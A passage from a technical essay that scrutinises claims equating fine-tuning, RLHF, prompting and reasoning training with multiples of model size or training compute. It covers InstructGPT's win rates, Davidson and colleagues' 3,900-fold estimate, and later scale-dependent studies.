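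However, the compression may not have been uniform. The text-generation setting that changed between the studies was top-p sampling, which prevents a model from choosing very unlikely words. Bai and colleagues dropped it because their RLHF models gave better answers without it, and then dropped it for the context-distilled models too. This may have put the baseline at a disadvantage, which would widen D as well as change the slope.

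The baseline models had also been tuned to some degree. The researchers recorded the next-token probabilities of a 52-billion-parameter model given the long prompt, then trained baseline models of every size to reproduce them. If learning from a much larger model helped the small models more than the large ones, it flattened the baseline and inflated M.

In the 2021 study, crowdworkers preferred a model with the full prompt to its context-distilled version about 53% of the time, a gap of some 20 points. Against prompted models, the assumed gain of 150 points would shrink to 130, and M for the smallest model would fall from 7.5 to 5.3.

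The prompt's effect can also be expressed as a multiple of model size. At 13 billion parameters, the full prompt beat a version with a single sample conversation 56% of the time, a gain of 42 points. Quadrupling the model to 52 billion parameters had added 35. By these estimates, adding thirteen sample conversations was equivalent to more than a fourfold increase in size, and it required no extra training. But each pair of models had only about 430 comparisons on average, so both gains have standard errors of roughly 17 points, and the gain from quadrupling the model could easily be the larger one.

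Taking D from the reward model's scores would be cheaper than collecting new human votes, but it would exaggerate the gain. Bai and colleagues found that these scores significantly overestimated the ratings that crowdworkers gave to successive versions of their model. Much of the error arose because the reward model had scored single answers to existing conversations, while the workers held new conversations with the models. Bai and colleagues also doubted that large gaps between models add up. If one model leads a second by 2 reward units and the second leads a third by 2, each lead implies an 88% win rate, and the combined lead of 4 implies that the first beats the third 98% of the time. They expected the true figure to be lower.

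The multiple also depends on what the workers were asked to judge. Models that Bai and colleagues trained only to be helpful won more helpfulness comparisons than models trained to be both helpful and harmless, but they were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The same model would therefore have different multiples for helpfulness and harmlessness. On programming problems, RLHF modestly improved the larger models, and a prompt with a couple of coding examples did slightly better.

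## InstructGPT and the hundredfold claim

InstructGPT applied the methods of OpenAI's summarisation study to requests of all kinds, over a much wider range of model sizes. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 model about 135 times larger. OpenAI scored fifteen models, but the hundredfold claim is based on only two of them.

### Fifteen models and forty contractors

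OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and had written most of those prompts themselves. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers of OpenAI's API, through which developers use its models. The test set had 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

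Ouyang and colleagues tested five types of model at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. These were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (a few worked examples before each request), a supervised model, an RLHF model, and an RLHF model that also continued to train on some of GPT-3's original text. They called the last type InstructGPT. Each model's score was its win rate against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which they chose because it ranked near the middle.

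Plain GPT-3 did worst. Prompting improved it, supervised fine-tuning improved it further, and RLHF did best. The researchers also fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions.

| Model with 175 billion parameters | Win rate over the supervised model | Elo points relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4 ± 2% | +176 |
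| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 29.8 ± 2% | −149 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 26.8 ± 2% | −175 |

The contractors also scored answers from 1 to 7. The FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as prompted GPT-3. Even the largest plain GPT-3 therefore probably won less than 30% of its comparisons with the supervised model.

### A lower limit with no upper one

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If plain GPT-3's ratings rise with size, M is above about 135 for the smaller model. This is only a lower bound, because no plain GPT-3 in the experiment was rated as highly as that model. Davidson and colleagues later estimated a lower bound of 3,900-fold for the equivalent gain in training compute on instruction following.

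Plain GPT-3's size curve was probably shallow, which would put M far above 135. A base model treats a request as text to continue. In samples that OpenAI picked to illustrate the difference, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was given a recipe and asked for a shopping list, and it replied with the recipe's missing baking step. (InstructGPT began with the same step, then gave a list with mostly invented quantities.) Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. A larger base model is better at continuing text, but this may not make it much better at following requests, because a plausible continuation of an assignment is often another assignment.

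Ouyang and colleagues begin their paper by observing that making language models bigger does not inherently make them better at doing what users want. This motivated their use of human feedback, but it also weakens the hundredfold comparison, because the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 may not have been much harder to beat than a small version.

The raters' mistakes would make the curve look flatter still. Two contractors who judged the same pair of answers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair has a better answer and the contractors err independently and equally often, each picks the better answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Under this rough model, an answer that is always worse still gets 16% of the votes. If the three sizes of plain GPT-3 all fell between 16% and the T0 model's 27%, their curve could rise by at most about 50 Elo points per tenfold increase in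 parameters.

If the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in 60% of direct comparisons, M would be about 3,500 at b = 50 and 88,000 at b = 25. The 60% is hypothetical, since Ouyang and colleagues quote direct win rates only for pairs of 175-billion-parameter models.

The mistakes could also hide a real benefit from size. If the largest plain model really stood 300 points below the supervised model and the smallest stood 500 below, a 16% error rate would make them look 64 points apart instead of 200. Comparing the plain models with each other would have given a better estimate, because the win rates would have been closer to 50%, where mistakes distort the gap less.

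### A better prompt for GPT-3

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%. These win rates correspond to gaps of about 300 and 155 Elo points. If Elo gaps are additive, the prompt closed about half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT without further training.

Two of the researchers competed to write the prompt. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted his two best attempts, and they kept the one whose answers got the highest score from the reward model. At a slope of 80 points per tenfold increase in model size, the roughly 145 points gained would be equivalent to making GPT-3 more than 60 times larger. InstructGPT's multiple comes from the same calculation, even though it would be odd to say that an hour of writing had turned GPT-3 into a model with more than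 ten trillion parameters.

However, adding rating differences does not predict win rates well in this experiment. InstructGPT's lead over the supervised model, added to the supervised model's lead over the FLAN model, gives a predicted win rate of 87% for InstructGPT against the FLAN model, but the actual rate was 78 ± 4%. Against the T0 model, the predicted rate is 88% and the actual rate was 79 ± 4%. Rater mistakes could account for both differences, since an error rate of 16% lowers both predictions to about 81%.

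The point gaps are inconsistent for prompted GPT-3. It trailed InstructGPT by 155 points in direct comparisons, and the supervised model trailed InstructGPT by 176, so prompted GPT-3 should have narrowly beaten the supervised model. Instead it did worse, with quality scores similar to those of the FLAN and T0 models, which lost to the supervised model more than 70% of the time. If prompted GPT-3 was really at their level, it was about 325 to 350 points behind InstructGPT, and prompting closed less than half of the gap between unprompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The estimate that prompting closed about half of that gap is therefore a loose one.

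Prompting probably changes the slope of the baseline as well as its height. Anthropic's 2021 study of prompted models gives two slopes, 180 and 58 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At those slopes, InstructGPT's 155-point lead over prompted GPT-3 would be equivalent to 7 or 480 times the parameters, respectively. Its 300-point lead over plain GPT-3, at 50 points per tenfold increase, would be equivalent to a million times the parameters. These figures combine different models and raters, so none is a good estimate, but they show how much the multiple depends on the choice of baseline.

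One of the academic tests shows the same effect without raters. On SST, which tests whether a model can tell positive snippets of text from negative ones, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 90.1% with no examples in the prompt. Plain GPT-3 scored 61.6% at that size and 89.8% at 175 billion, so InstructGPT's tuning was equivalent to making the model roughly thirty times larger. With fifteen examples in the prompt, plain GPT-3 at 6 billion scored 93.0% and InstructGPT 92.3%, and M fell to just below one. On this test, the tuning had mostly helped the model identify the task, and the examples did that equally well.

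According to Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had its few-shot prompt. This result is considerably stronger than the one people usually quote, because the prompt should have removed many cases in which GPT-3 failed to recognise a request.

### Whose preferences, and on which requests

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data also evaluated its answers. To check whether the model had only learned their preferences, OpenAI hired a second group from the same two suppliers. This group had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, but it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original contractors did. Its members also agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6% for the original contractors.

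The researchers ran a similar check on the reward model. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four, and used it to predict those of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices had been in the training data. Most of what the reward model learned was therefore shared across contractors.

This is good evidence against overfitting to individuals, but both groups came from the same narrow labour market. Of the 19 original contractors who answered a survey about themselves, almost three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI had also selected the original contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor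 each, so the votes provide little evidence of which requests people disagreed about.

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to give more weight to truthfulness and harmlessness on most tasks in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's win rates therefore reflect a somewhat different standard from the one used in its training.

The choice of prompts is a more serious problem. The test prompts, like the training prompts, came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on a web page called the Playground. Because those models followed instructions, the customers wrote instructions. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. Those prompts often set up a pattern to continue, such as a numbered list of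 baby names with the third line left blank.

The results did not change significantly on requests written to suit GPT-3, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This check matters more than the one with a second group of contractors. If GPT-3 had lost only because the requests were formatted as instructions, most of InstructGPT's lead should have disappeared.

Both sets of prompts still came from OpenAI's customers before 2022. For most of the project, these were people admitted from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the training data was in English. Contractors labeled about 57% of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. Another company's customers might send a very different mix of prompts.

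### Tests on which InstructGPT fell behind

Ouyang and colleagues also ran their models on standard academic tests, and InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of them. DROP asks questions that require counting or comparing facts in a passage, SQuADv2 asks questions about a paragraph that may not contain the answer, and a third test measures translation from French to English. Since the researchers published scores for plain GPT-3 at three sizes, these tests have the size curve that the preference claim lacks. Drawing straight lines between the sizes, on a logarithmic scale, gives the size of the plain GPT-3 that would match the 175-billion InstructGPT:

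| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | Matching plain GPT-3 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.2 | under 1.3 billion | under 1/135 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 33.3 | 50 billion | 0.29 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 59.9 | 12 billion | 0.07 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 69.9 | about 175 billion | about 1 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 34.3 | 4.7 billion | 0.03 |
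| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 36.8 | 16 billion | 0.09 |

On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, the largest InstructGPT scored lower than the smallest GPT-3, a model less than a hundredth of its size, when neither was given examples in the prompt. By the reasoning behind the hundredfold claim, human feedback would have reduced the larger model's effective size more than a hundredfold.

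That conclusion would be as misleading as its opposite. DROP compares the model's words with a short expected answer, such as "25 to 44", so a model that replies in a full sentence loses marks even when it is right. With four example passages in the prompt, the gap shrank from 12 points to 2, which suggests that much of it was due to format. InstructGPT probably lost marks on DROP for the same reason that GPT-3 lost some votes on customers' requests: it did not answer in the expected form. The translation gap is harder to attribute to format, because InstructGPT remained 3 points behind even with fifteen examples.

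InstructGPT did better on other tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, it scored 80.7% without examples, compared with 78.1% for GPT-3. Extending GPT-3's curve gives an M of 2.3. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the hundredfold claim did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

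The RLHF models trained without any of GPT-3's original text are the clearest evidence that preference ratings and test scores can diverge. With no examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter version scored below the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. Adding the original text to the training raised its SQuADv2 score from 43.7 to 59.9 and its translation score from 24.2 to 34.3. But contractors rated the two versions about the same on customers' requests, so their equivalent sizes were also about the same.

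### Useful to customers

The best defence of the hundredfold claim is that OpenAI wanted to know whether its customers would find the small InstructGPT or the large GPT-3 more useful, and measured almost exactly that by comparing the models' answers to requests like the customers' own. This comparison doesn't require a size curve or any assumption about Elo ratings. The result also held up with new contractors, with prompts written for GPT-3, and with a better prompt for GPT-3, which is more checking than most such comparisons receive.

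InstructGPT's answers were also better in more than presentation. In tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3 models. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs. People who wanted a summary therefore had good reason to prefer it. But these results are averages over the three model sizes, so they do not show how the 1.3-billion-parameter model alone compared with the largest GPT-3.

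Ouyang and colleagues were fairly careful in what they claimed. They described InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general. They noted that it still invented facts, accepted false premises, and usually followed instructions that could lead to harm.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* made the comparison public in January 2022 and suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. It argued that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, and so could teach the model little that was new. If this is right, a multiple of size describes the gain poorly. A model 135 times larger would normally have more knowledge, whereas tuning helps the model use the knowledge it already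 has.

Later versions of the claim went further. In *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, Andresen (2022) wrote up a talk by Long Ouyang for Scale AI, which had supplied some of the contractors. Andresen wrote that the small model had won with "less than a hundredth of the compute" and advised readers to invest in human feedback rather than bigger models.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model takes about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute to run. That fraction is too low for training because it leaves out the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters regardless of the size of the model it was used to train. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. If OpenAI trained its smaller models on the same amount of text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would have taken about 27 petaflop/s-days and the 6-billion-parameter model about 125. Together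 that is about one twenty-fourth of GPT-3's training compute, not counting the tuning itself or the contractors' time. Only a developer who already had a reward model could leave out the 125.

The qualification about customers also became less prominent. In the March 2022 version, Ouyang and colleagues limited their conclusion about cost-effectiveness to "our customers' natural language task distribution". In the NeurIPS version, published later that year, they kept the comparison with a hundredfold increase in model size but left out that limit.

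## The estimate that InstructGPT was worth 3,900 times the compute

OpenAI's votes on InstructGPT support the claim that it was worth at least a 135-fold increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues used the same votes to derive a gain in training compute of at least 3,900-fold. Every GPT-3 model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute grew in proportion to size and the two figures measure the same thing. The 3,900 figure comes from multiplying two comparisons, a step that the votes only partly support.

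### One unit for unlike improvements

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve a finished model without repeating its main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, access to a web browser, or a program that picks the best of many answers. Researchers test these techniques on different tasks, and it is hard to say whether ten more points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues used training compute as a common unit because more of it tends to improve performance on most tasks.

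The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, divided as well as possible between model size and text, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model that has the same training compute and also the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step requires a curve of performance against compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and few of the papers they used had tested enough model sizes to fit one. They usually looked for a small improved model that beat a larger ordinary one, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound. When several pairs on a benchmark qualified, they generally kept the highest ratio. This is sensible when scores are exact and the curve rises, because the highest of several true lower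 bounds is the most informative. When scores are noisy or the curve is flat, it tends to select a pair in which the large model happened to do badly.

The curve fit could also be wrong. For Minerva, a Google model, a straight-line fit on a mathematics test gave an estimate that fine-tuning on scientific papers and taking a majority vote among the model's answers were together worth 1.2 million times the compute. Davidson and colleagues thought some of the estimates from such fits were implausibly high and suspected that a straight line was the wrong shape.

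### How 30 and 130 became 3,900

Davidson and colleagues derived three multiples of model size from InstructGPT's win rates. Prompting helped GPT-3 more than making it 130 times larger. Supervised fine-tuning improved on prompting by more than a 30-fold increase in size, and RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase. These numbers are ratios between the sizes OpenAI tested, since 175 billion parameters is about 130 times 1.3 billion and 30 times 6 billion. Multiplying the figures for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF gives 3,900.

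The baseline for this figure is GPT-3 with a prompt, which is stronger than the plain GPT-3 used in the hundredfold claim. Including the multiple for prompting would raise the product to 507,000. A plain GPT-3 equivalent to the smallest InstructGPT would then have about 660 trillion parameters.

Even the figure of 3,900 comes from a comparison with a model that nobody has built, a prompted GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters. By the rule for choosing pairs, a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model beat a 175-billion supervised one, and a 6-billion supervised model beat a 175-billion prompted one. Combining these results requires knowing how large a prompted model would have to be to match the 175-billion supervised model. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that supervised fine-tuning, which was worth at least 30 times the compute at 6 billion parameters, is worth at least that much at 175 billion.

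That assumption may be wrong. In OpenAI's earlier test on news articles, supervised training had the same effect as multiplying the smaller model's parameters by 1.7 and roughly halving the larger model's. If the multiple on customers' requests fell from 30 at 6 billion parameters to 4 at 175 billion, the product would be 520.

The paper's own footnote to this estimate also gives 520, in the calculation "4*130=520". Davidson and colleagues do not explain the 4. It is close to 4.6, the ratio between the two smaller model sizes, so it may be left over from a draft that compared a different pair. The current summary that Davidson and colleagues published with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives typical gains of 5 to 30 times and includes neither 3,900 nor 520.

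The rating gaps provide a rough check. Prompted GPT-3 had quality scores similar to those of the FLAN and T0 models, which were about 160 Elo points below the largest supervised model. If a tenfold increase in size adds 110 points to prompted GPT-3, it would have to grow 29-fold to close that gap, and M would be about 3,900. With the two slopes from Anthropic's 2021 study, 180 and 58 points per tenfold increase, M would be about 1,000 or 77,000. But prompted GPT-3 did slightly better against InstructGPT than the supervised model did. If it was that good, there is no gap to close and the lower bound falls back to 135. So 3,900 is possible, but the votes are too inconsistent to make it a lower bound.

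### A lower score and a multiple above 130

Davidson and colleagues found that InstructGPT had gained little or nothing over GPT-3 on many standard tests. On three others, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so they reported a gain of more than 130 times. Two of the three tested summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The third was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite answers based on common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

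The summarisation scores in the appendix to Ouyang and colleagues' paper measure how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. GPT-3 scored 0.182 at 1.3 billion parameters, 0.197 at 6 billion and 0.196 at 175 billion. The smallest InstructGPT scored 0.214. GPT-3's score barely changes between the two larger sizes, so a tiny improvement is enough to beat the largest model. The smallest supervised model, at 0.198, also beats it and would also get a multiple of 130. For each of the twelve models, the appendix lists the same score for news as for Reddit, so one of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error.

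The TruthfulQA result is stranger, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on it than GPT-3 of the same size. If both papers used the same measure, training that lowered a model's score received a compute multiple above 130. The appendix gives, for each of three prompts, the percentage of answers that were true and the percentage that were both true and informative. One prompt contains six example questions with answers, another tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and the third combines the two.

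| Measure | Prompt | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 6 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Examples | 31.2 | 22.0 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| True | Instruction | 34.0 | 41.4 | 57.0 | 35.5 |
| True | Both | 33.5 | 34.8 | 43.8 | 32.2 |
| True and informative | Examples | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| True and informative | Instruction | 21.2 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 33.9 |
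| True and informative | Both | 21.8 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 24.2 |

The anomaly is in the first row. InstructGPT's score of 29.7% is 1.5 points below that of GPT-3 at the same size, but 1.3 points above that of the largest GPT-3, which did worse than the smallest. The rule for pairs therefore gives a multiple above 130. The four-step definition gives two multiples, 1.3 and 270, because straight lines through GPT-3's scores cross 29.7% at 1.7 billion parameters as the scores fall and, if extended, again at about 350 billion as they rise. Both gaps between InstructGPT and GPT-3 could also be due to chance, since a score near 30% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

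With the instruction alone, the small InstructGPT gives far fewer true answers than the largest GPT-3, and its multiple is about 1.4. But most of the large model's true answers are uninformative under this prompt. When answers must be both true and informative, the small InstructGPT beats GPT-3 of its own size with every prompt, by 9 points with one and 13 with another. So the tuning probably made the model more useful on these questions. The multiple is still unreliable, because a 135-fold increase in size raised GPT-3's score on this measure by at most 6 points. Davidson and colleagues also report a gain above 220 for WebGPT on TruthfulQA, which depends on the same shallow curve.

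The opposite error appears in Davidson and colleagues' re-estimate of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. On Aqua, a mathematics test, the technique raised the score of a 52-billion-parameter model, but without it, a 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 52-billion one. The fitted line therefore sloped downward, and the improvement came out as a gain of 0.05, as if the model had become twenty times smaller. They called that estimate meaningless. The estimate above 130 in the first row of the table has the same fault, but is harder to notice because they expected a large gain.

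### Can many rough estimates make a good one?

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged most of these problems. They called the win rate an "overly optimistic" measure of InstructGPT's gain because it was also the training objective. They also warned that a high CEG may only mean that extra compute does little to improve performance on the task. Their method allows them to exclude measures of alignment or safety that have little to do with capability, so they could have excluded the preference votes.

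The definition also requires models that divide their compute well between model size and training text, which the GPT-3 models did not do. Every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 230 tokens per parameter and the largest had fewer than two. OpenAI could probably have used the largest model's compute to make a better one by training a smaller network on more text. A baseline of well-trained models would then improve more steeply with compute, and InstructGPT's multiple would be lower.

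When the tuned and untuned curves are not parallel, two reasonable definitions of the gain also give different results. The first measures how much more compute an ordinary model would need to match the improved one, and the second measures how much compute the improvement saves at the same performance. Suppose tuning adds 100 Elo points at one billion parameters, and each tenfold increase in scale adds 80 points for untuned models and 100 for tuned ones. The gain is then 18-fold under the first definition and 10-fold under the second. Davidson and colleagues used the first definition and reported each gain only at the scale of the original experiment.

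In their defence, they argued that uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate. They surveyed fourteen techniques in detail and found that most were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and several more than 20 times. An error in a single estimate is unlikely to change this summary much. If InstructGPT's gain were 135 times instead of 3,900, it would still be above 20.

However, averaging only removes errors that point in different directions. Researchers tend to publish comparisons with larger models when their own technique wins, which biases the estimates upward. The rule of keeping the best pair adds to this bias, as do undertrained large models. But many of the figures are lower bounds, so the true gains could be higher. The survey is decent evidence that techniques that need little compute can be worth ten times the compute on tasks that suit them, but it adds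 little support for a gain of thousands of times. Davidson and colleagues placed little confidence in their highest figures, which came from combining techniques.

### Reasoning models

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. OpenAI trained o1, the first of these models, with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their training compute. They used the curve to find how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1.

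On a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times the compute. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

These scores count correct answers, so they do not depend on raters' patience or taste for long answers. A fitted curve also gives an estimate instead of a bound set by the available model sizes. The curve may be too steep, which would understate the gain, because it attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, even though those models also had better training methods.

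Measuring a model on what it was trained for is a problem with benchmarks too. Reasoning training works best on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. OpenAI reportedly found that an early version of o1 was little better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing, so the equivalent gain in compute on those tasks would be close to 1x.

The estimate also mixes training with longer thinking. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long. They attributed roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to the extra thinking. More pretraining compute would not necessarily make each answer longer, so a tenfold gain of this kind takes more compute to use. A single multiple may also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*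 found that reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) use a controlled experiment to show how much the accounting matters. They had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. They tested the smaller models on 18 benchmarks, where a panel of language models compared each answer with a reference.

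Reasoning usually helped a lot at equal size. On open-ended mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning scored slightly higher than a 14-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers, which implies that reasoning was worth more than a 4.7-fold increase in size. But the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them took more compute. A 1.5-billion reasoning model did about as well on these problems as a 7-billion plain model, and its fine-tuning took 1.6 times as much compute. Reasoning was therefore worth 4.7 times the parameters but only about 0.6 times the fine-tuning compute.

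The relevant figure depends on whether the developer also has to pretrain the models. Boizard and colleagues started with models that another company had pretrained, and they counted only the further training. If pretraining were included, the smaller model would look much better. On open-ended tasks, reasoning matched or beat plain training at equal compute once models had at least 7 billion parameters, so its value in compute also depended on scale.

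### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single multiple with one that varies with compute. They trained small language models of two designs, the Transformer used in nearly all current language models and the LSTM that it replaced, and compared their loss, a measure of error in predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. They extrapolated a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017.

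Most of the smaller refinements they tested had about the same modest value at every scale. They extrapolate that AI training in 2023 was 3,360 times more efficient than training with an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, both of which become more valuable as compute grows.

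Gundlach and colleagues also found that a set of changes with a predicted combined gain of 21.7 gave only 7.9 when used together. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that combined techniques would fall short in this way. The individual multiples behind the 3,900 already allow for much of the overlap between techniques, because OpenAI applied RLHF to models that already had supervised fine-tuning, and Davidson and colleagues compared the supervised models with a prompted GPT-3. A more serious problem with multiplying them is that they depend on scale.

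It is uncertain how far the finding extends. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations of compute, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, the pattern might partly reflect what they were looking for.

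There is less evidence about techniques applied after the main training. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, no study gives a clean function from compute to compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for these techniques. Forethought expects reinforcement learning on checkable problems to depend on scale, since training can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds. For RLHF, Anthropic's roughly parallel lines suggest a fairly constant gain in rating across model sizes, but a later study found that larger models benefited less.

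Researchers can't fill this gap by measuring loss, even though loss changes more smoothly than votes and needs no raters. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised models for 16 passes over the example answers. Loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass, but further passes produced models that people preferred. Measured by loss, most of that training would have a CEG below one.

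A better baseline might help more than a different measure. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. Base models with more training compute often scored lower than those with less, so a base-model curve can be flat or falling. The best scores among tuned models rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to the best tuned models on a knowledge test but far behind on instruction following and mathematics, so a CEG measured against base models would tend to be inflated on those tasks.

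A developer could instead compare a new tuning method with this curve of the best tuned models. The calculation would be less likely to divide by a slope near zero, but it would measure the method's advantage over existing tuning, not the value of tuning a base model. The closest equivalent in the InstructGPT data is the comparison between RLHF and supervised models, for which Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 130-fold without any multiplication.

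## Imitation models and long answers: how the result depends on the judge

Preference votes can support a claim about model size only if raters notice what a larger model does better. Answers can also win votes through length, layout or a confident tone, and different groups of raters can prefer different answers. Both effects change the rating gap D, and therefore the multiple M, even though the models' abilities stay the same.

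### Small models that sound like ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models to imitate ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. When 71 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, they rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

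That 70% includes ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate could be anywhere from 35%, if the whole 70% were ties, to 70%, if there were none. If 40% of the comparisons were ties, the two models would be level. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's size, but if it had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, imitation would have been equivalent to more than a 13-fold increase in size. The true multiple would be higher because ChatGPT was itself tuned, and an untuned model would have to be larger to match it.

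Tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving gave a very different result. None of the benchmarks improved when the models trained on general ChatGPT conversations, and some scores fell. One of them, Natural Questions, asks for facts that can be found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on it, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Model | No imitation | General ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
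|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The untuned models' scores rise by about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters. On that slope, general imitation reduced the 13-billion-parameter model to the level of an untuned model with 4.6 billion parameters, an M of 0.36. Training on answers to similar questions gave an M of 4.2. Neither figure is precise, because the slope comes from two model sizes and whole-number scores, but the drop from 20 to 15 after general imitation was measured directly. Judged by votes, general imitation would have an M above 13.

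The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone was 57% for untuned LLaMA and 98% for the imitation model. Gudibande and colleagues show one answer, about a machine-learning algorithm, that has the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but is completely wrong. A crowdworker who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice.

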